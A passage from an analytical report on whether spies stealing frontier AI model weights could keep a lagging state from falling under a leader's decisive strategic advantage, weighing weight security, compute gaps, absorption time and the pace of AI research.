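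Suppose instead that the spies have an 80% chance of stealing each new model, independently of the others. They are almost certain to get at least one of the six models completed in a year, but they have only a 26% chance of getting all six. If they miss one, they can try to steal the next one two months later, so the danger for the laggard is a long run of failures. Such runs are more likely in practice than the assumption of independence suggests, because spies with a hidden foothold in a company's network may be able to copy model after model, but may lose access to all of them at once if the company finds it.

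RAND reports that most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, which supports the idea that spies could keep their access. But those intrusions were mostly into organizations that didn't expect to build a decisive weapon. A government that believed its next model could give it dominance would search its networks more thoroughly, restrict access and perhaps move the work to a military site. The laggard's spies would therefore be most likely to lose their access when its leaders relied on them most.

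### Whether weights can be protected

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he calls this view reasonable and gives much of the evidence for it. An attacker has many ways in and needs only one of them to work. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran had gone to great lengths to secure it. The Natanz operation, known as Stuxnet, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and few companies could expect to withstand an attack with that budget.

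Commercial competition also discourages companies from improving their security. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A company that halved its speed to improve security would fall behind, and some of its researchers might leave for a competitor. American laboratories also couldn't simply require security clearances, because many of their essential staff aren't citizens. Ladish guessed that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited a RAND suggestion that the necessary research could take as long as five years.

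Brundage replies that a developer doesn't have to protect everything. He expects many research ideas to leak, because a person can remember an idea and explain it in a sentence or two. But nobody can memorize a model's weights, which are terabytes of numbers, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers need only the model's answers. A data center could therefore let questions in and answers out while making it very hard for the weights to leave.

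RAND's SL4 requires hardware limits on the flow of data, which could lengthen T even after a successful break-in. Suppose the hardware lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the system that stores the weights. Copying a three-terabyte model would take 300 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time. A thief who compressed the model to half its size, losing some quality, would still need 150 days.

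A popular product is harder to protect this way. A service that sent a billion people 1,000 words each per day would send out about six terabytes of text, twice the size of the model. Limiting the total flow would be useless, because a thief could hide the weights among the answers. Brundage suggests allowing only certain kinds of data through each cable, at a set daily volume, and reviewing anything unusual. That would help, but a thief could try to disguise the weights as ordinary text. The defense works better for internal models, which matter most to the argument, because a model with a few hundred users sends out far less data.

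Brundage also gives examples of successful security. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and set it off in New York, and companies protect cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars while people all over the world rely on them every day. These examples show that strong security can be compatible with regular use, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop a superpower's spies. The bomb example mainly concerns terrorists, since a superpower can build its own weapons. A cryptographic key is small enough to stay inside a specialized device, while a model's weights have to be spread across thousands of chips whenever the model runs. Brundage hopes for confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted even while using it, but says the available versions couldn't yet handle models of commercial size.

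His goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That might be enough to deter a rich state with plenty of chips, which would rather train its own model. A state that can't get the chips doesn't have that option, and might pay far more than the training cost to steal a model. The United States restricts China's access to chips, so meeting his goal would be less reassuring for China, the case that matters most.

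The two sides disagree less about current security than their labels suggest. Brundage accepts that companies on their current path wouldn't stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. Ladish calls the situation bad but thinks the problem is solvable without new fundamental science. Arnold wants government-audited data centers and vetted staff for the riskiest models, but notes that building such facilities takes years while AI advances within months. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments and companies will pay for strong security before they build a model that could give a decisive advantage.

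Based on the evidence from 2026, a superpower determined to steal a current frontier model would probably succeed within a year or so. This is much less certain for the model after next, particularly if the American government takes over its protection. Under Brundage's approach, strong protection for weights would lengthen T, but leaks of ideas would keep shortening the independent catch-up time G.

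### Why an average delay misleads

Nobody has good data on T, but a simple calculation shows what an estimate would have to include. Suppose spies have the same chance of success every day, however long they have been trying. T then follows an exponential distribution, and if the average wait is m months, the chance that they still have no copy after t months is e^(−t/m).

Let the average theft lag be six months, the absorption time A three months and the conversion time D 12 months. Suppose also that the laggard's own research would take more than a year. On average, theft and absorption together take nine months, which seems to leave three months to spare. But the thief must have the copy by month nine to be able to use it well by month 12. The chance of missing that deadline is

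e^(−9/6) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

If T were always exactly six months, the chance would be zero. The risk comes from the spread around the average. Half of all thefts would happen within about four months, while an unlucky minority would take much longer. With A and D unchanged, other averages give these results:

| Average theft lag | Average total with absorption | Chance that theft comes too late |
|---|---|---|
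| 3 months | 6 months | 5% |
| 6 months | 9 months | 22% |
| 9 months | 12 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 15 months | 47% |

The average can also mislead in the other direction. In the last row, the average total is longer than the conversion time, but theft is still slightly more likely than not to come soon enough.

An exponential distribution is probably too smooth. Spies who already have a foothold when the leader completes the model may copy it within weeks, but if the leader has shut them out, they may need years. Suppose there is a 75% chance that T is two weeks and a 25% chance that it is 22.5 months. The average is still about six months, and the chance of being too late is 25%, close to the earlier figure, but spies who are too late now miss by more than a year.

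The earlier example of a strike can also include the chance of theft. In that example, the laggard's leaders saw a 70% chance that their own research would be too slow. If they also see a 22% chance that theft will be too slow, the probability P that the leader stays ahead long enough to dominate is 0.7 × 0.22, or about 0.15. That is well below the 0.4 at which a strike with large downsides became worthwhile, but above the 0.1 that justified a covert cyberattack with small ones.

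P rises for as long as the spies fail to steal a copy. After six months without one, they have only three months left to get a copy in time for it to be useful. The chance that they will miss the deadline is then e^(−3/6), or about 0.61, so P is 0.7 × 0.61, or about 0.42. A laggard that chose to rely on its spies when the leader completed its model would therefore have a reason to strike six months later, provided that a strike was still as likely to work and would have no worse consequences for the laggard.

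## What a thief needs before stolen weights become power

The estimates of how often theft would come too late assumed that a laggard would need three months to start using a stolen model well. In that time the laggard would have to run the model on the chips it has, rebuild the software around the model, learn to train it further, and put it to work in laboratories, industry and the armed forces. Some of these steps take days, and others may take years. Nobody is publicly known to have completed them all with a stolen frontier model, so the evidence comes from published models, chip counts and older thefts of weapon designs.

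### Running the model

About a week after Meta's LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran it on a laptop. Gerganov's task was easier than a spy service's would be, because Meta had already published the model's design and the code to run it, and LLaMA was tiny by today's standards. But engineers can work out much of a model's design from the weights file, and Chinese companies already run very large models of their own, such as K3.1 Pro.

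The thief may also have to adapt the model to different chips. American companies build their models for chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, while the main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in 2025 that Chinese-made chips had begun to run popular models. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Ascend 950PR now runs DeepSeek V4. A competent team could probably get a stolen model working within days on Nvidia chips, which China also has, and within weeks on Huawei's.

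Running one copy of a stolen model takes few chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 24 chips can hold a three-terabyte model like K3.1 Pro, and 32 would leave some room for the calculations. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. A spy service could therefore test a stolen model in a single room, but it would need far more compute to use the model on the scale its maker does.

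### The compute gap

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

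If both sites ran the same model with equally good software, the leader would run 14 copies for each of the thief's. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so if their figure for Colossus 2 is right, the leader could run from 8 to 31 copies for each of the thief's.

National compute totals are a better guide than two sites to how many copies each country could run. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can run in different cities with little contact. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total. Adding up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 33 Horingers. Working backward from how much AI China uses gives 2.8 million, though its author acknowledges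 that this estimate involves more guesswork.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in compute at about nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls on chip exports, cites an estimate of 11 to one if the United States adopts them. Nine to one is a reasonable working figure, but it may overstate how much compute China could use to run a stolen American model. China's total may include chips rented from Western cloud companies. A spy service could hardly run a stolen model on those, and China might lose access to them in a crisis. In November 2026 the US government was already moving against smuggled and rented chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

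The thief couldn't close the gap quickly by building data centers, so for the first year or more after a theft it would have to work with roughly the chips it already had or had ordered. Workers began clearing land at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The site should reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt site in the same region may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

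### What fewer copies can do

How much a nine-to-one gap matters depends on the job. Suppose searching a country's power-grid software for flaws takes one copy of the model a million hours. A leader running 90,000 copies would finish in about 11 hours, and a thief running 10,000 in 100 hours. The thief would finish less than four days later, which hardly matters if the flaws remain open for months.

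The compute gap matters much more when the two sides' copies work against each other or when more work always brings more benefit. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China elsewhere. If China spent half of its 1 unit of compute on research and the United States spent the same amount out of its 9, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's 0.5.

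These ratios assume that both countries give similar priority to the same tasks. A government that feared for its survival could take chips away from shopping sites and chatbots, while American companies went on serving paying customers. With nine times as much compute in the United States, the outcome would depend on the shares:

| Share of US compute on the task | Share of Chinese compute on the task | American copies per Chinese copy |
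|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9 |
| 25% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.9 |

Export controls have a similar weakness. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) observes that the controls hurt a whole AI industry more than any single training run, because a country short of chips can still gather enough for one project. That country could also gather enough for a stolen model. The leader could respond by moving its own chips to the same task, but only if it knew about the theft or saw its effects.

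### The case that compute matters less

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, dispute the idea that military danger grows with the compute behind a language model. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a small model to pick out radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which also doesn't require a giant data center.

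The examples show that a state can get useful weapons from cheap AI. They also weaken the case for theft, because a laggard that can build such models itself doesn't need to steal a frontier model. But drones that recognize tanks won't reassure a state that fears domination by far more capable AI.

Efficiency is a better reason to doubt how much the compute gap matters. Chinese companies have had to economize on chips, and in *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) credits China's open sharing of models with keeping the country close to the frontier despite its shortage. A thief could also use a stolen model to train a smaller one that did a particular job with a tenth of the compute. The leader could do the same, so the ratio between them wouldn't necessarily change. But the thief could run ten times as many copies as before, which might be enough for a task such as finding flaws in software.

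Domestic chip production is less promising in the near term. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's compute output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its compute output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

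Electricity isn't the main obstacle. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's boom in power generation could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a little over twice as much. If China learned to make advanced chips in quantity, it could probably power them. A writer in the discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when it might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines. That would be too late to help with a model stolen in 2027.

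China could also link its scattered data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that a network connecting 40 Chinese cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, but it doesn't show that the network can do this when training a frontier model, which would be the hard test. Linking sites would matter little for running copies of a stolen model, because the copies can already work separately. It would help more with training, but it wouldn't add any chips.

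### Rebuilding the software and training the model further

A developer runs its model with other software that spreads the work across chips and lets the model search files, run programs and check its own results. A thief who took only the weights would have to replace that software. Chinese laboratories have similar software, but they would have to adapt it to a model trained with someone else's tools. They could study how the developer's product behaves if the model were public, but they would have less information if it were used only internally, unless the spies had also copied the code.

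Huawei's chips would make this work harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. H100-equivalents don't account for this because they measure only peak arithmetic speed. If poor software let a thief use its chips only 70% as efficiently as the leader used its own, a nine-to-one gap in compute would become about thirteen to one in useful work. The thief might need weeks to get adequate tools running and many months to match the leader's efficiency.

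Outsiders can modify a model without knowing how its maker trained it. Luong reports that by March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Many of these derivatives involve only small changes, but small changes would be enough to teach a stolen model about Chinese military equipment. An experienced team could make them in days or weeks.

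Improving the model's general ability is harder. Moonshot took about three months to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, even though it had built K3 and knew which experiments had failed. A thief would lack the leader's training data and its records of failed experiments. It could train on Chinese chips, though Epoch AI expects this to cost more than training on Western ones. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

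### Why stolen plans did not produce equal fighters

States that used espionage to copy foreign weapons have often gained less than they hoped. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019, *International Security*) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitating the leader's technology no longer saves a rising state much time or money. It compares China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship less than three years later.

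Gilli and Gilli's most familiar example is the F-35. Chinese spies went after its designs, but a design doesn't give a country the factories, materials and skilled workers to make the aircraft. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) says that China lagged in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software, and that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. The other essential parts must also be more reliable than that. If a plane had 1,000 essential parts and each had a 0.1% chance of failing on a flight, all of them would work on only about 37% of flights.

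Much of the knowledge needed to meet such standards is tacit: engineers and technicians learn it by practice and never fully write it down. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." China has made progress since 2019, and in November 2024 it publicly unveiled the J-35A, a stealth fighter often compared with the F-35. But that was about 15 years after the first press reports that hackers had taken F-35 data, so even if the stolen designs helped, they did not let China catch up quickly.

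Most of this finding doesn't apply to weights. A thief doesn't have to imitate the model, because an exact copy gives answers as good as the original's when it runs on suitable chips with suitable software. The weights already reflect the engineers' tacit knowledge of how to train the model. The thief can also duplicate the file at almost no cost, whereas every F-35 has to be built in a factory. And a model that is good at programming can help write the missing software needed to run it.

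But the chips that run the model are the kind of product Gilli and Gilli had in mind. Making the best ones requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, in the Netherlands, has managed to build, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Stealing a model doesn't give China those machines or all the know-how its researchers would need to build the next model, although a stolen model that was good at AI research could teach them some of it. The F-35 case is therefore a poor guide to whether a thief could use one stolen model, but a better guide to whether it could match the leader's industry.

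### Putting the model to work

Hacking is probably the quickest use of stolen weights. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It reported in May that the developers of the Firefox browser had fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. The developers were looking for flaws to repair, but an attacker could use the same ability to break in. They had Anthropic's own product, whereas a thief would first need to get the stolen copy running. After that, an experienced hacking unit might need only a few weeks to benefit.

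A thief could also start using a stolen model for AI research quickly, since its researchers already work with similar models. But a shortage of compute would limit this work more, because researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running the model. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times faster with equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If the square-root rule held for a ninefold compute advantage, the larger side would work about three times faster. The leader could therefore keep pulling ahead while the thief learned to use the stolen model.

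Estimates of how quickly militaries can adopt AI differ widely. Anthropic says that a government can field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years" and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company sells AI and wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, and its paper gives no example of a new model going into service that fast. The claim is plausible when a better model is added to a system that already uses AI, but much less so when an army needs new drones, new training or commanders willing to trust the AI.

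The online essay *Opposing Data Centers* reports that the American Replicator program, which began in 2023 and aimed to field several thousand unmanned systems, had produced only hundreds by mid-2025. It also cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 Chinese military procurement documents, which found AI contracts worth $535.5 million over 2023 and 2024. That is a small sum for a military of China's size, though it wouldn't include secret contracts. The essay also describes a conflict between China's centralized military command and the local decisions that AI could make possible.

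Factories and offices would probably take longest. American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, partly because owners had to rebuild their plants to benefit. AI software spreads faster than motors did, but companies still have to change their equipment and habits. China may be good at this. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms and Found China's* (Zhou, 2026) reports a survey that was favorable to China's use of AI in the physical world. Anthropic thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

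However, a stolen model is harder to spread through an economy than a homegrown one, because wide use could expose the theft. The thief could present it as a Chinese model, but American researchers might recognize it from its answers. Keeping it to a few trusted laboratories and military units would limit its use in industry much more than its use in hacking and research.

Slow adoption doesn't always put the thief at a disadvantage, because the leader's armed forces and companies may be slow too. If the American military took three years to make good use of a new model and the Chinese military took three and a half, the difference would be six months. The delays in Replicator, an American program, are evidence that the leader would also need time.

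No single value of A fits all these uses. If the leader hoped to disable its rival by hacking, the thief might need only a few weeks after the theft to gain a similar ability, so the main delay would be the theft itself. If the leader hoped to win by running millions of AI researchers and workers, a thief with a perfect copy of the model could still be unable to keep up until it had far more chips.

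## Whether a lead shorter than the theft delay can still be decisive

How much protection theft gives the laggard depends on the conversion time D, the time a leader must stay ahead to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. In the earlier example, theft took six months on average, absorption took three, and D was 12 months, which left a 22% chance that theft would come too late. Other values of D give very different results:

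| Conversion time | Last month in which a theft is still useful | Chance that theft comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% |
| 6 months | Month 3 | 61% |
| 12 months | Month 9 | 22% |
| 24 months | Month 21 | 3% |

If D, the time the leader needs to gain a decisive advantage, is two years, spies have plenty of time to steal the model. If D is three months, even an immediate theft is useless, because the thief needs three months to learn to use the copy.

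Published views on D range from days to never. The essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* examine how fast AI progress could make even a small lead decisive. At the other extreme, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring that the leader be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. By that standard, a leader that expected its rival to have a working copy in nine months would have to use those months to make the rival permanently harmless, for example by disarming it.

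D includes the time it takes for the leader's AI to become good enough, for someone to turn its ability into a weapon or an operation, and for the leader to decide to use it. People who expect D to be short are mostly thinking of the first step, while their critics are mostly thinking of the other two.

### How long past leads lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared AI with earlier races for strategic technologies. These are the gaps between the first two states in five of them:

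| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

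The fusion entry is debatable, because the Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union didn't test a modern two-stage bomb until 1955.

Bostrom compared leads like these with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it took days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish before the next one had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably develop side by side. If it took between a few months and a few years, either outcome would be possible, since leads in past races were about that long.

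These are only a few races, all between superpowers that were trying hard, but they are a fair guide to how long a lead might last. They are a weaker guide to how long a lead has to be to be decisive. Even with espionage, the fission gap gave the United States a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, which it didn't use to dominate the Soviet Union. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war. The early American arsenal was also small. So either four years was shorter than D, or D was irrelevant because the leader wasn't willing to act.

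### Why a fixed delay can mean a growing gap

AI could differ from bombs and satellites because it can help to build its own successor. If the leader's AI makes AI research faster, each month of delay costs the thief more than the month before. Let L be the age of the thief's copy by the time it is in full use, and d the time in which the leader's capability doubles. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

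2^(L/d)

With T at six months and A at three, L is nine months:

| Leader's capability doubles every | Doublings in nine months | Leader's advantage over the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| 3.5 months | 2.6 | 5.9 times |
| 3 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 1 month | 9 | 512 times |

The rows for 7 and 3.5 months are based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR first found that this length doubled every seven months, but for more recent models it doubled about every 3.5 months. At the faster pace, if the leader's newest model could handle 12-hour tasks, a nine-month-old copy could handle tasks of about two hours.

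An eightfold advantage on such a measure may give much more or much less than eight times the military power. If a rival's network has five serious flaws and the old copy can find all of them, a better model adds nothing. But if the flaws are so subtle that only the newest model can find any, the old copy is useless to a defender looking for them.

If the doubling time stays constant, a fixed theft delay keeps the laggard behind the leader by a constant ratio. With a doubling time of three months, a laggard that always steals models nine months late is always behind by a factor of eight. Whether theft protects it then depends on whether a factor of eight is enough for dominance. If it is, the laggard is in danger even if its spies reliably steal every new model.

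The ratio grows if the doublings get shorter, which automated research might cause. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. A nine-month-old copy is behind by a factor of 3 in month 9, about 6 in month 18 and 74 in month 27. A theft delay that looked safe for a year and a half could therefore suddenly become dangerous. This pattern can't continue past month 30, when the doublings would become infinitely short, and a shortage of chips or ideas would slow them before then.

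To stay within a factor of two, the thief must get each copy into use within one doubling time. That becomes difficult when the doubling time is a month or two. AI may help with hacking, but recruiting an employee or moving terabytes out of a data center unnoticed could still take as long as it does now.

### When the thief does research too

The thief can also use its copy for AI research. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every three months and spies manage to steal a model only once. By the time the copy is in full use, it is nine months old and the thief is behind by a factor of eight. Over the next year, the leader's capability doubles four more times. The thief ends that year seven doublings behind, a factor of 128, if it does no research, but stays behind by a factor of eight if it does research as fast as the leader.

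The thief probably can't go that fast, because the leader has about nine times as much compute. Under the square-root rule described earlier, the thief would work about a third as fast as the leader and gain 1.3 doublings in the year. It would end up 5.7 doublings behind, so the gap would have grown from a factor of 8 to about 51. Without the thief's own research, the gap would have been more than twice as large.

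The true figure could be higher or lower. The thief's research assistants are older models than the leader's, which should slow the thief down. But the thief is following the leader, so it knows what is possible and can pick up ideas from publications and the leader's former employees. A further theft would also bring the thief back to a factor of eight. It could then apply any training methods or data it had developed for the old copy to the new one, though it would have to run the training again.

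Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips for experiments limits research. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, the thief would work only a ninth as fast as the leader and end the year behind by a factor of about 94. But if compute limits research that tightly, it also limits how much the leader's AI can speed up the leader's work, which makes the leader's progress less likely to accelerate in the first place.

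### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" (2019) that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In a soft takeoff, AI transforms the world gradually and through many projects. Kokotajlo assumed, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano had predicted, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

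Kokotajlo then claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

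Kokotajlo's argument depended on research speeding up more than spying. Spies would still be people who had to work their way up inside other organizations, so thefts might become only slightly more frequent while each month's secrets became far more valuable. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but foreigners had decades to steal it and a whole economy to steal it from. An AI project is a single organization that may have to keep its secrets for only a few months. In the terms used here, he expected D to shrink while T stayed about the same.

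Christiano replied that a company that hoarded its inventions would fall behind competitors that sold theirs and spent the proceeds on more compute. But he agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress sped up. This concession matters more to the argument from theft than his objection does, because that argument is about states. Another reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as American companies now do.

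Other readers discussed what this report calls absorption time. One thought that 0.3 years would be too short for a slower team to learn to use stolen source code as skillfully as the team that wrote it. Another expected this learning to speed up along with everything else, because AI could automate much of the testing. The second view seems more plausible for weights, which a thief can run without understanding them, but less so for the chips and data centers needed to use them at scale.

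Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 a year, the rival is three years behind. If AI then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival discovers 100 a year, and the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to keep a three-year lead, which is hard if most new ideas are public and help both sides.

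He compared the two projects to identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong tailwind provides most of the acceleration for both, the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects. He still thought one company might gain such an advantage if it initially did about 30% of the important research.

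A reader then asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". The answer depends on what the leader wants to do. Thirty secret ideas about hacking could be as useful with a four-month lead as with a three-year one, if the leader can attack within a week. Thirty ideas about missile defense are much less useful with the shorter lead if the missiles take three years to build.

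The correction also means that theft adds little when both sides share most of the progress, because faster research then shortens the independent catch-up time G while T stays about the same. Theft matters more when the leader keeps most of its progress secret, because G then stays long. Leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, so Kokotajlo's tailwind is probably weaker now than when he wrote.

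### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and personnel, and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

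Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the uncertainty is large. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. If capability had been doubling every year before the change, a twofold speed-up would raise the leader's advantage over a nine-month-old copy from 1.7 to 2.8 times. The full range of estimates would put that advantage between 1.8 and 4.5 times. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers.

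In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the change. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so something else can produce a jump this large. METR's staff, who saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't, also thought other factors had probably contributed more than AI in late 2025.

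*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before the later stages of training, measured by "loss", which is lower when predictions are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

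A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that research sped up sevenfold. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using compute it already had. That would produce a steep drop in loss without help from AI, and loss wouldn't keep falling at that rate. Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

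Early evidence from July 2026 suggests that AI agents can do the engineering of AI research but struggle with other critical parts, and a second model failed in the same ways. If engineering took half of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only twice as fast unless the other work also sped up.

For D, the important question is whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the case for the first step. Compute could limit the second step, since extra researchers help less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

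Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labor is nearly useless unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson says the doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before METR's report, but far from inevitable.

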